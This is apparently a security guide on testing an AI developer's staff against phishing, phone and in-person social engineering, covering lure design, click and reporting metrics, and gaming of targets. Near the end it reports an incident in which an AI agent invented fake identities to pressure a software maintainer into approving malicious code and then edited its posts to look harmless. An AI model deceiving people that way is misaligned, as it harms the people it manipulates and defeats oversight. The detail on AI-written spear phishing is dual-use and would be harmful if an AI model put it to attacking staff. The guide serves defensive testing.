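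The landing page tests whether an employee who clicked the link will also enter information or approve a request. A fake password page would be a poor test at Larkfield, where everyone logs in with a security key. A page that asks the employee to let an outside application read their files would be more useful, since a security key doesn't prevent someone from approving such a request. Pressing the button should grant no access, and the page should record only that the employee pressed it. If the page has a text box, it can discard the contents in the browser so that they never reach the testers.

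The landing page can reveal the test immediately or show a neutral error. An immediate explanation spares people worry and gives them feedback while they remember the email, but they may then tell colleagues about the test. Larkfield can show the neutral error for the few hours when most replies arrive, if the security team can reassure anyone who calls.

For each recipient, the records should include:

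- a random identifier, the assigned group and the version of the lure
- when the message was sent and delivered, and to which folder
- when each link was opened, and by what kind of device and network
- when the person submitted something or reported the message

The reporting button in *Phishing in Organizations* let employees add that they had opened the link or attachment. This feature is worth copying because an employee who admits to clicking gives the security team a chance to respond.

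A debrief can also explain the results. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) asked people why they had or had not clicked. Those who clicked could answer straight away, while the others received the questions about a week later. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion. In its debrief, Larkfield could ask staff the same question and whether a colleague had warned them.

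Testers also need to be able to withdraw a lure. The company in *Phishing in Organizations* had to cancel one that posed as a message from the chief executive because it confused staff. Trying the lure on the controllers first might reveal such a problem, and a correction written in advance would limit the damage.

### A lure for fewer than ten people

Mass simulations leave out narrowly targeted attacks, which AI developers have already faced. Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, from a company that sells email security, describes a May 2024 campaign against fewer than ten people, all apparently with a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* reported that the attackers wrote from a free email account and posed as a user who had problems with an AI tool. They said the attached file contained the details. Opening the shortcut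 inside it would display a harmless-looking document while installing software that let the attackers control the computer.

Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but OpenAI later said that its employees were among the targets. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the attackers emailed both work and personal addresses, and the company's security controls kept the messages out of work inboxes. Those controls don't cover personal accounts. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip.

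Larkfield could model a test on this case by choosing eight researchers whose names and work addresses are easy to find online. An outside account would send each researcher a fault report about a Larkfield model, with a harmless file that notifies the testers when someone opens it. The message would contain few cues that it was phishing, but its premise alignment would vary because a researcher who often answers users' questions would find it more natural than one who never does.

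The test should start with Larkfield's normal filters in place. If the filters stop the message, the testers can record that result and then deliver the message directly to see what the researchers would do. The testers should track each copy separately. A researcher trying to be helpful might forward the file to the product support team and so spread a malicious file. If one researcher reports the message, the testers can see whether the security team finds the other seven copies without outside help.

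Eight people are too few for a meaningful click rate, so the result should be a written account of each case. The test would also leave out staff's personal addresses, which the real attackers used but which are off limits here. Larkfield can partly make up for this by asking staff in a drill how they would report a suspicious work-related message sent to a personal address.

### Experiments with AI-written lures

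Writing a convincing message for one person used to take an attacker considerable time. Heiding and colleagues tested how far AI could automate this work with the models of 2024. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and email lists at universities, and assigned them at random to four groups:

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control: adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts, the same for the whole group | 54% |
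| Researched and written by AI for each recipient | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the difference between 54% and 56% is meaningless. The gap between these groups and the control group is much larger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the human experts did equally well. Participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers their field of work, so the result may not apply to employees who have done neither. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some may never have seen the email.

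The time and cost figures are more useful to a test designer. Researching and writing one message by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated version cost roughly four cents and needed no human time. An attacker who can write individually to all 40 Larkfield staff with access has less reason to send a generic email. The later paper *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 101 participants and click rates, so it doesn't count as a second experiment.

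A much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), used 7,700 participants' email addresses to search for personal information and produce individual messages. Fame Systems, an IT vendor, says in *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026) that the participants were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Phishing Tackle, which sells phishing simulations, reports that personalised messages cost about three US cents each and nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic ones. Both vendors are describing other people's research. A tripled click rate can still be low, and a rise from 1% to 3% would matter much less to a security team than a rise from 15% to 45%. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, recommends including personalised attacks in staff training.

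Other recent experiments measured opinions instead of clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on social media posts more realistic and less suspicious than archived phishing emails. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people tended to find it (correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails). Such ratings can help a designer choose between lures but can't predict a click rate.

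*Engineered Persuasion* compared messages with four levels of workplace information, each adding to the one before, a design that would also suit a field test. Larkfield could randomly assign staff to similar levels, from only a name to a current project, and see at which level more people click. It should keep the story and the request the same at every level. If it wants to compare AI with human writers, it should give both the same information about the recipient.

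A person should check every AI-written message before it goes out. Heiding and colleagues' tool profiled the wrong person in 4% of cases, which would be one or two of Larkfield's 40. A model could also pick up a detail about someone's family or health that the test plan puts off limits.

Real attackers have used AI for this purpose too. OpenAI found that accounts linked to the 2024 campaign had asked ChatGPT which themes would interest government employees and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. OpenAI judged that the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere.

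### Faults that spoil the data

Security software often opens links in incoming mail to check them, and the testers' server may log each visit as a click by the employee. In *Phishing in Organizations*, the system that analysed reported emails could also follow their links, so a tester who counted every visit might record a failure for an employee who had correctly reported the email.

Testers can find these false clicks by including a few mailboxes that nobody reads, since any click from them must be automatic. They can also add a hidden link that only software can find. Automated visits often arrive within seconds of delivery, come from a data centre, or open every link at once. None of these signs is conclusive, because an employee may click quickly or use a company network that routes traffic through a data centre. Testers should therefore write the rules for excluding visits before they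 see the results. Submissions are more reliable than clicks because scanners seldom press a button to approve a request.

Spam filters cause the opposite error. If a lure lands in the spam folder, a low click rate may reflect the filter rather than the staff. Heiding and colleagues found that many email programs blocked their original control message, so they made it less suspicious until every program they tested accepted it. This allowed the comparison to continue, but the control email was no longer ordinary spam. Larkfield should send each lure to test accounts on every mail system it uses and check the delivery log before calculating any rates.

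Many testers use allowlisting, an exception that makes the mail system deliver their messages without the usual checks. The test then measures how staff respond to messages that get past every filter. Suppose filters stop 95% of similar messages and 10% of staff click when one arrives. The simulation would show a 10% click rate, although only 0.5% of attempts would lead to a click, and both figures are useful as long as they aren't confused.

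An allowlist may also remove the warning that a real message would carry. In *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who saw no warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times in a similar-sized group that saw a short one. Larkfield should keep its normal warnings on the lure. It should also limit the exception to the testers' server and remove it after the test, because an attacker could use it too.

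Employees who warn each other also change the results. Tóth and colleagues used random groups partly to reduce this, since people who sit together were less likely to receive the same email at the same time. But a developer would want these warnings in a real attack, so testers shouldn't discourage them. Testers can record when the first warning appears and report clicks before and after it separately.

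Repeating an email creates a similar problem, because people may recognise it without having become better at detecting phishing. NIST lists similarity to an earlier exercise among the possible causes of a low click rate, in advice quoted by AAPC's *Understand How the NIST Phish Scale Works*. But if every round uses a new email, a change in the click rate may only mean that the new email was easier or harder to detect. Larkfield can avoid both problems by sending one email to a random half of the staff and another of similar difficulty to the other half, then swapping them in the next round. Each person sees a new email each time, and the testers can compare the same two emails across both rounds.

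## What click rates and reporting rates measure

Suppose Larkfield sends its parcel notice to all 1,500 staff. Sixty people click the link, 25 of them press the button on the landing page, and 180 people report the email. The click rate is 4%, the submission rate 1.7% and the reporting rate 12%. The click rate depends not only on how careless staff are, but also on whom the testers counted, how persuasive the email was and how busy people were that morning.

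### Numerators and denominators

| Measure | Calculation | What it can indicate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery rate | Copies that reached an inbox ÷ copies sent | How much the filters stopped | How staff would have responded |
| Open rate | People who opened the email ÷ people whose copy arrived | Roughly how many had a chance to respond | Whether they read it; some email programs block or preload the image that records an opening |
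| Click rate | People who followed the link ÷ people sent the lure | How many found the message worth pursuing | Whether an attacker would have gained anything |
| Submission rate | People who entered credentials, ran a file or approved a request ÷ people sent the lure | How many took the step an attacker needs | Whether another control would have stopped the attack |
| Reporting rate | People who reported the lure ÷ people sent it | How many recognised it and acted | Whether the others noticed anything |
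| Time to first report | Time of the first report minus time of delivery | How soon the security team could respond | Whether the team did respond |
| Repeat failure rate | People who failed at least twice ÷ people tested at least twice | Whether failures cluster in certain people | Why they do |

A click rate can change a great deal depending on whether it is calculated from emails sent or emails opened. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a large research university sent to its staff between 2016 and 2020. Staff clicked on 12.5% of the emails sent. In the campaigns that tracked openings, they opened 35%. If that open rate held throughout, about 35% of opened emails led to a click. The rate per email sent is more useful for estimating how many clicks an attacker would get from a mailing, and the rate per email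 opened is more useful for judging how people respond to a message they have seen.

Excluding unused accounts also raises the click rate. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied nearly 20,000 employees of the medical centre UC San Diego Health and left out anyone who had not logged in to the email system during the eight months of tests. This makes sense, because people can't fall for emails in accounts they don't use. But if a company adopts this rule halfway through a year, its click rate will rise even if nobody behaves differently.

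A person can also click and then report. Hydari and colleagues therefore counted "safe handling", which means reporting an email without having clicked it. If 15 of Larkfield's 180 reporters had clicked, the results would look like this:

| | Reported | Did not report |
|---|---|---|
| **Clicked** | 15 | 45 |
| **Did not click** | 165 | 1,275 |

The largest group, 85% of staff, neither clicked nor reported the email. Some of them may have recognised it and deleted it, while others never saw it. Lain and colleagues point out that a report, unlike the absence of a click, is evidence that someone detected the email.

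Some companies combine the rates into one score. *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023) uses a "resilience factor", the reporting rate divided by the submission rate. If fewer people report than submit, the factor is instead the submission rate divided by the reporting rate, with a minus sign. Larkfield's reporting rate of 12% and submission rate of 1.7% give a factor of about 7. It is safer to publish the counts, because the factor doesn't show how many people submitted information. A company with rates of 4% and 1% has the same factor as one with 40% and 10%, although the share of people who submitted is ten times higher in the second. The factor also jumps from 1 to just below −1 when reports fall slightly below submissions.

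### What an attacker gains from a click

Researchers disagree about whether a click is a failure. Lain and colleagues counted only submissions as failures, because people often open a page to check whether it is genuine. Ho and colleagues counted clicks, and their lures imitated attacks that steal credentials or infect a computer when someone visits a page. Counting clicks is appropriate if a visit alone can infect the computer, but otherwise it overstates the harm.

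Testers can't use a fixed ratio to estimate credential submissions from clicks. In Hydari and colleagues' data, the submission rate was 3.0% in the campaigns that asked for credentials, about a quarter of the overall click rate. In *Phishing in Organizations*, 73% of recorded clicks led to a dangerous action, either submitting credentials or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). The 73% is an overestimate because the company could not detect when someone opened an attachment and closed it again.

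The harm from a click also depends on the company's other controls. At Larkfield, a stolen password isn't enough to open an account because the company uses security keys, and a malicious file should fail to start because laptops run only approved programs. An attacker still learns from a click that the address is active and that its owner responds to this kind of story, and a browser flaw could make the click much more harmful. Even so, a 4% click rate is less dangerous at Larkfield than at a company without these controls.

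Testers can record what each action would have given a real attacker. For example, a Larkfield employee who approves an outside application would expose whatever files they can read. If the employee is one of the 40 with access to weights, those files might contain the names of current projects, which would help the attacker write a convincing request.

### Separating the lure from the staff

Ho and colleagues' lures had very different failure rates in the same workforce. An email about resetting an Outlook password caught 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy caught 30.8%. An email on a similar subject to the vacation policy, enrolling for staff benefits, caught only 7.6%. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a conference talk about the same study, Dameff and Mirian (2025) said, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!"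 A security team that sent the vacation email in spring and the password email in summer could report a 94% fall in failures even if no one had become more careful.

Testers can use the Phish Scale to see that two lures differ in difficulty, but not to estimate how many extra clicks the difference causes. To estimate that, they need to design the comparison so that the lure and the staff don't change together.

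A common-lure design sends every group the same email at about the same time, as with Larkfield's parcel notice. To compare one quarter with the next without sending anyone the same lure twice, Larkfield could divide its staff at random into ten groups of 150 and send the lure to a different group each quarter. This works only if earlier recipients don't describe the email to colleagues. Even then, groups of 150 are too small to reveal a modest change.

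In a rotated-lure design, groups receive the same set of emails in different orders. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to four orders, and one of these included the same lure in the second and eighth months. The simplest version is the swap of two emails between random halves of Larkfield's staff, which might produce these illustrative results:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
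| Half A | Difficult lure: 12% | Easy lure: 3% |
| Half B | Easy lure: 4% | Difficult lure: 9% |

Larkfield would have seen the click rate fall by 75% if it had tested only half A, and more than double if it had tested only half B. Averaging the two halves in each quarter removes the effect of the lure and gives click rates of 8% and then 6%, a fall of 25%. Averaging each lure's click rates across the two quarters gives 10.5% for the difficult lure and 3.5% for the other, so the difficult lure was three times as effective.

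The remaining fall from 8% to 6% could have several causes, such as training, staff turnover or a holiday. To attribute it to training, Larkfield would need a randomly chosen comparison group that received no training.

Statistical adjustment can help when a company uses many lures. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises*, Siadati, Palka and colleagues (2017) analysed 115,080 test emails sent to 19,180 people at one organisation. According to Ho and colleagues, each person received a random selection from 26 lures, and the researchers used a regression model to estimate the effect of training. Such a model needs enough people to have received each lure. It also can't correct a comparison in which everyone received one email in March and a different one in June.

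### What a test of 40 people can show

Suppose each of the 40 has a 3% chance of falling for a particular lure, and one person's response doesn't affect another's. The chance that a given person does not fall for it is 0.97, so the chance that nobody does is 0.97 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 30%. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70%

Halving each person's chance of failing to 1.5% lowers the chance of at least one failure only to about 45%. Lowering it to 5% would require each person to fail no more than about once in 780 emails. If an attacker sent four such lures in a year, and each person had a 3% chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one failure would be about 99%.

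A test result also has a margin of error. If none of the 40 people fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), because at that rate all 40 would pass about one time in twenty. If two people fail, the observed rate is 5%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 17%.

Larkfield tested everyone with access, so these ranges cover only how the same 40 people might respond to an equally difficult email on another day. They don't account for a harder lure, which could have a failure rate well above 17%.

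A drop from two failures to none would therefore be weak evidence of progress. If the underlying rate had not changed, two failures across the two rounds would both occur in the first round about a quarter of the time. A rotated-lure design removes the difference between lures, but a sample of 40 people is still small.

For a group this small, it is more useful to find out what happened in each case. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) covers four and a half years of phishing exercises, with participant feedback from the last three exercises. Its sample was only about 70 staff, all in one unit of a US government research institution. A developer could similarly ask each approver what they were working on when the email arrived and what made them trust or doubt it.

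### When people's responses are not independent

The 70% figure assumes that the 40 people respond independently, but they share projects, deadlines and a chat channel. Suppose one lure in ten matches what the whole team is doing that week, and each person has a 21% chance of falling for it. For the other nine, the chance is 1%. Each person's average chance is still 3%, but the chance that at least one person falls for a randomly chosen lure drops from 70% to about 40%.

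This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker who knows what the team is working on can send the matching lure rather than pick one at random. That lure would almost certainly catch someone, and would catch about eight people on average.

Shared circumstances also weaken two-party control. If an attacker needs both a particular engineer and a particular approver to make a mistake, and each has an independent 3% chance of making one, both would do so about 9 times in 10,000. In the example with the matching lure, both would do so about 45 times in 10,000. Testers should therefore look at who failed together as well as how many people failed.

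Warnings have the opposite effect. If the first person to spot the lure tells the rest, fewer people fail, and the later responses depend on the first. In either case, 40 dependent results contain less information than 40 independent ones, so the usual confidence interval can be too narrow.

If four of the 40 each had a 21% chance of failing and the other 36 each had a 1% chance, the average would still be 3%. If their responses were independent, the chance of at least one failure would rise slightly, to 73%.

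### Fifteen months of tests on 14,733 employees

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun of ETH Zurich, provides the most detailed public evidence on how these measures change over time. The researchers worked with a company that had more than 56,000 employees and whose business included logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent each of 14,733 employees eight different simulated phishing emails, five with a link to a fake website and three with an attachment.

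| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emails sent | 117,864 | 100% |
| Clicks | 6,680 | 5.7% of emails |
| Dangerous actions | 4,885 | 4.1% of emails |
| Reports of simulated emails | 11,035 | 9.4% of emails |
| Employees who clicked at least once | 4,729 | 32.1% of employees |
| Employees who took a dangerous action at least once | 3,747 | 25.4% of employees |

About one employee in 24 made a dangerous mistake in an average test, but a quarter of employees made one at some point. Ho and colleagues found the same pattern at the medical centre, where 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth. A company that runs one test and treats everyone who passed as safe will therefore misjudge many of them.

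In the eight-email study, 896 people took a dangerous action on two or more emails, and one person did so on six. These 896 were 24% of the people who failed at least once and 6% of all participants. Some of them were probably just unlucky, since about 600 people would fail at least twice even if every employee had the same 4.1% chance of failing on each email. Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. They attributed most of this gap to lasting differences between people, which might include the demands of their jobs, and 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points to the earlier click and the training page that followed it.

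The group without warnings took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in the group with short warnings and 893 in the group with detailed ones. The warnings cut dangerous actions by about two-thirds, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions. But the company put these warnings only on its tests, not on real emails that its filter flagged as suspicious. Participants may have learned that a warning meant a test, so the effect could be smaller in everyday use.

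The half of participants assigned to a training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The page was meant to reduce later failures, but participants did not have to read it.

A questionnaire suggested one explanation. Among the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose an answer saying the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed the company had blocked a real attack. The evidence is thin, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. The researchers concluded only that this way of delivering training had failed, and later trials found small benefits.

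During the study, 4,260 participants reported at least one email, and reports continued at a steady rate throughout. On average, 68% of reports were correct, or 79% if spam also counted as worth reporting. Participants who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more. However, the comparison group included people who had reported only harmless emails, so some of that difference may reflect who was already better at spotting phishing.

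The IT department could handle the volume of reports. An automated system processed most of the 7,191 reports of emails that were not tests, and people decided the remaining 689, about one and a half a day. In the last five months, employees reported 918 real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked reports to 252 large campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

It is unclear how well these rates would apply to an AI developer. Employees who used one specialised program all day, such as shop staff, made more mistakes than office workers or people who rarely used a computer. They reported 8% of the simulated emails, compared with 22% for office workers. The researchers said they did not know whether their results applied to companies of specialised IT workers, a description that fits AI developers fairly well.

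### Is reporting speed a better measure?

A large company can't eliminate clicks on phishing emails, but one employee who reports an email can protect everyone who hasn't opened it yet. This is the main argument for judging a company by how fast its staff report. In *Phishing in Organizations*, about 10% of reports arrived within 5 minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. Emails that drew few reports overall were reported just as quickly as the others.

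The researchers estimated that a phishing campaign reaching 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with one arriving within 5 minutes "with high probability". The chance of such an early report depends on the lure. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving in the first 5 minutes, the chance of at least one is 57% with 8 reports and 93% with 25. The researchers also inferred reporting times from emails sent at random moments, because they never sent one email to thousands of people at once.

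The number of recipients matters even more. Using the office workers' reporting rate of 22%, and assuming that people act independently and 35% of reports arrive within half an hour, the chances of at least one report are:

| People who receive the lure | Within 5 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 researchers | 16% | 47% |
| 40 people with access to weights | 59% | 96% |
| 1,500 staff | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

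Fast reporting is therefore a good defence against mass mailings but a much weaker one against the narrow attacks that AI developers have faced. A larger group will usually produce a faster first report even if its members are no more alert, so Larkfield can't compare the time to first report for a company-wide email with the time for an email to the 40.

An early report is useful only if the security team acts before the attacker does. Suppose a lure reaches Larkfield at 9:00. An engineer approves the attacker's application at 9:03, and a colleague reports the email at 9:05. An analyst reads the report at 9:25, removes the other copies at 9:35 and cancels the application's access at 9:50. Larkfield has met its target of a report within 30 minutes, and removing the other copies protects everyone who has not opened the email, but the attacker has had 47 minutes to copy the engineer's files.

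The test should record all of these times, along with how many people had submitted something before each one. It should also cover an hour when reports might go unread. When staff in Berlin start work at 9 a.m., it is usually midnight in San Francisco, and an early report may wait for hours if nobody there is on call. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting speed because employees at the medical centre had several ways to report an email. A developer whose staff also have several ways would have to combine the records before measuring speed.

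Reports from people who fall for a lure can be the most valuable, because they show the security team which accounts to secure. *Phishing in Organizations* found that only 6% of the people who took a dangerous action and saw no training page reported the email immediately afterwards. Almost all of those who did ticked the box saying they had opened the link or attachment. But in 13% of all reports of simulated emails, the person ticked the box without having opened anything, so the security team would have to check each case.

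More reports are not always better. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) warns of unnecessary costs and says that people may become less willing to report over time or leave reporting to someone else. Reporting stayed steady over 15 months in *Phishing in Organizations*, which suggests that a decline is not inevitable, at least where software sorts the reports and employees hear back about their mistakes.

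Reporting speed is a better indicator than the click rate of how quickly a company could contain a mass mailing. Larkfield still needs the submission count for the 40, because one approval may be enough to start an attack and a report may come too late to stop it.

### How people game a target

When a manager's bonus or reputation depends on one of these measures, the easiest way to improve it is often to change the test.

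| Target | Easy way to meet it | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Lower click rate | Send easier lures, or test during the summer holidays | The text, date and difficulty rating of every lure |
| Lower submission rate | Make the landing page look obviously fake | Screenshots of the page |
| Higher reporting rate | Hint that a test is coming, or encourage staff to report every newsletter | The share of reports that were correct |
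| Faster first report | Tip off one colleague | Who reported first in each round |
| Fewer repeat failures | Test less often, or leave out people who failed before | The number of tests each person received |
| Higher resilience factor | Choose a lure that almost nobody falls for | The counts behind the ratio |

Click rates can be misleading even when nobody is dishonest. After complaints about a difficult lure, a security team may choose an easier one next time, and the click rate will fall. Staff may also learn to recognise the testing company's emails, or avoid every link, including those in genuine security notices.

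Rewards have a similar weakness and may not work. Lain and colleagues promised some employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email and observed no benefit.

Larkfield can make the results harder to game by having someone outside the security team draw the lures at random from an agreed pool. The testers should set the rules for excluding people before sending the first email, and publish the counts for every round, including those with poor results. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* describes an organisation that combines its measures with data from earlier exercises into a single risk score. Such a score may be convenient for a board, but it makes a change of lure harder to notice.

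If managers insist on a target, a better choice is something the security team controls, such as removing all copies of a phishing email within 15 minutes of the first report. An analyst could still meet this target by deleting every reported email unread. The testers can check for this by having a colleague report a few genuine emails and seeing whether the analyst deletes them.

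## Testing staff by phone, in person and through hiring

Unlike phishing emails, tests by phone or in person show how staff behave when they get suspicious and the tester answers their questions or argues back. Each attempt takes much more work than an email, so a developer may have only six calls or one office visit to learn from.

### The model from finance

Financial regulators have worked out in detail how to run such exercises. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets out its version, which banks and other financial firms use, in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). After the preparations, a test has three main stages:

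1. **Threat intelligence:** An outside company studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords, employees' social media posts and ways into its buildings. It then describes at least three complete attacks.
2. **Red-team phase:** Testers turn these descriptions into a plan and spend at least 12 weeks trying to reach agreed targets, called flags, on the bank's live systems. Only the exercise controllers know.
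3. **Joint review:** The controllers tell the defenders about the test. Both sides write reports and replay the attack together. They also do what the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders collaborate.

The Bank of England has run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. It also begins with threat intelligence, moves on to an attack and ends with a review and a plan to fix the weaknesses. In the EU, major banks must undergo threat-led testing at least every three years, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary of the rules by the law firm A&O Shearman.

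Testers under TIBER-EU can deceive staff by email, by phone or in person, and can place people inside the company under false pretences. The company has to consent and get legal advice first. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) also requires the test plan to set ethical limits for social engineering and explain how the testers will protect people's privacy.

Real attackers may prepare for months, and they ignore the law. To make up for this, the controllers can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, and log it. Anyone reading the result needs that log, because testers who reached the flag after a leg-up have not shown that an outsider could reach it.

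Much of this would work at an AI developer, and the ECB says that any organisation can use the framework. The replay seems especially useful for testing staff, because a help-desk agent and a tester can go through a call together and find the moment when the agent stopped doubting the caller. Starting with threat intelligence is harder, given the lack of documented weight thefts.

A developer that arranges its own test also lacks the independent test manager whom the authorities assign to each TIBER-EU test. This manager can refuse to recognise a test if, for example, someone has cheated or the test has not been kept secret. A developer could give an outside expert the same power by contract. A developer that is hiring quickly should also test more often than every three years, because the staff it tested last time may by then be a minority. Repeating a few calls every quarter would be cheaper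 than repeating the whole exercise.

### Four kinds of live test

| Test | What the tester tries to achieve | Failure | What to record | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to the help desk | Get a login reset or a new security key registered | An agent makes the change without completing the identity checks | Which checks the agent made or skipped; what the agent gave away; when someone reported the call | The change would lock out a real employee, or the agent is distressed |
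| Call or video meeting as a colleague or executive | Get an approval, a document or a change to access rules | The employee acts before confirming the request through a separate channel | What the employee asked, whom they contacted and what they did | The employee is about to touch real weights or involve an outsider |
| Office entry | Reach an agreed room and leave a harmless object there | Nobody stops the tester, or nobody finds the object by an agreed date | Route, doors, times and every challenge | Guards or police respond, or anyone tries to restrain the tester |
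| Approach outside work | Learn something on an agreed list of protected facts | The employee reveals a listed fact | Which facts came up, and whether and when the employee reported the conversation | The conversation turns to family, health or money troubles, or the employee wants to leave |

The general stopping rules in the test plan apply to all four as well.

### Calls to the help desk

Attackers have used social engineering against large companies. In September 2023 hackers disrupted the casino company MGM Resorts, reportedly after one of them phoned its help desk and posed as an employee. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. Caesars, another casino company, told US regulators that its attackers had deceived an outside IT support firm. The chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary committee that the hackers who broke into the company in April 2025 had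 used impersonation and that a third party was involved. The retailer expected to lose about £300 million in profit.

If a supplier's agents can reset a developer's logins, the test should include them, provided that the supplier agrees in writing. Testing only the developer's own help desk would not show whether an attacker could get a login reset by calling the supplier's.

Impersonating a real researcher could lock that person out of their account and expose their files, so the controllers can add a fictitious employee to the staff directory for the tester to impersonate. This employee has an empty account and a controller listed as their manager. If an agent phones the manager to check, the controller can record the call and deny the request.

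The callers should know different amounts about the employee. One might know only the employee's name and job title, which anyone could find online, while another also knows the employee number. If agents follow the rules and still accept the second caller, retraining them won't help, because the checks rely on facts that an attacker can collect.

An agent who refuses the request can still make the attacker's next call easier by saying which answer was wrong, so testers should record this as a partial failure. A real attacker can also keep calling until someone gives in, unless the first agent who refuses warns the others. To test whether agents warn each other, some of Larkfield's six calls should ask for the same account, a few hours apart.

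A help desk could pass the test by refusing every request. To rule this out, the controllers can ask a few real employees to request a replacement key on the same days as the test and measure how long they wait. If the checks keep researchers from working for a day, help desk staff will come under pressure to skip them.

### Posing as a colleague or an executive

In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting in which all the other participants, including an imitation of the chief financial officer, were AI-generated. At an AI developer, an impostor might instead ask an employee to approve access to the weights before a deadline.

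Staff can resist this attack without recognising a fake face or voice. An approver passes the test by phoning the executive back on the number in the directory, even if they believed the caller completely. Granting the request without calling back is a failure, even if the approver thought the voice sounded odd.

A developer can therefore run a useful version of this test without imitating anyone, by having the real executive phone an approver and ask for an exception to the rules. If the approver agrees, a good imitation would probably have worked too. This also avoids making a recording that someone could misuse to clone the executive's voice. The test doesn't show whether staff would notice a poor imitation, but that matters less if they always call back.

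Testers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. For example, they could pose as the chief executive when making a request to some approvers, and as a colleague of equal rank when making the same request to others. With only eight approvers, as at Larkfield, testers will learn the most from how the approvers explain their decisions afterwards, which may show whether they felt able to refuse a superior.

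### When the persuader is an AI system

Attackers may soon leave some of these conversations to AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

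In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a chat. The AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a chat about something else, and the professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made far more factual claims. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

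These results apply only partly to an AI developer's staff. The participants were paid volunteers who had no duty to refuse and broke no rule by giving away part of a £1 bonus, whereas an approver has a procedure to follow and could lose their job. The experiments also used only text. An AI system might lose much of its advantage on the phone, where it has to talk at roughly human speed, but the experiments didn't test this. The findings apply most directly to a help desk that works by chat, where an attacker could send a long, plausible answer to every objection within seconds.

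The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That would matter to an attacker who hoped to win over an engineer slowly, but hardly to one who needed a single approval that afternoon.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was closer to a real attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a cybersecurity challenge it ran 122 times in July with several models. In one run, an agent (an AI system that acts by itself over many steps) tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them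 look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. AISI could not be sure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. A single failed attempt is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed.

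The maintainer was in a similar position to an engineer who reviews code at an AI developer, or an approver under two-party control. A developer can build a test on this case by having several apparent colleagues support the same request for access. The approver passes by checking who they are, however many agree. The case also shows a risk that no test of employees would cover. Developers use a lot of public software, and an independent maintainer could let an attacker's code into their systems.

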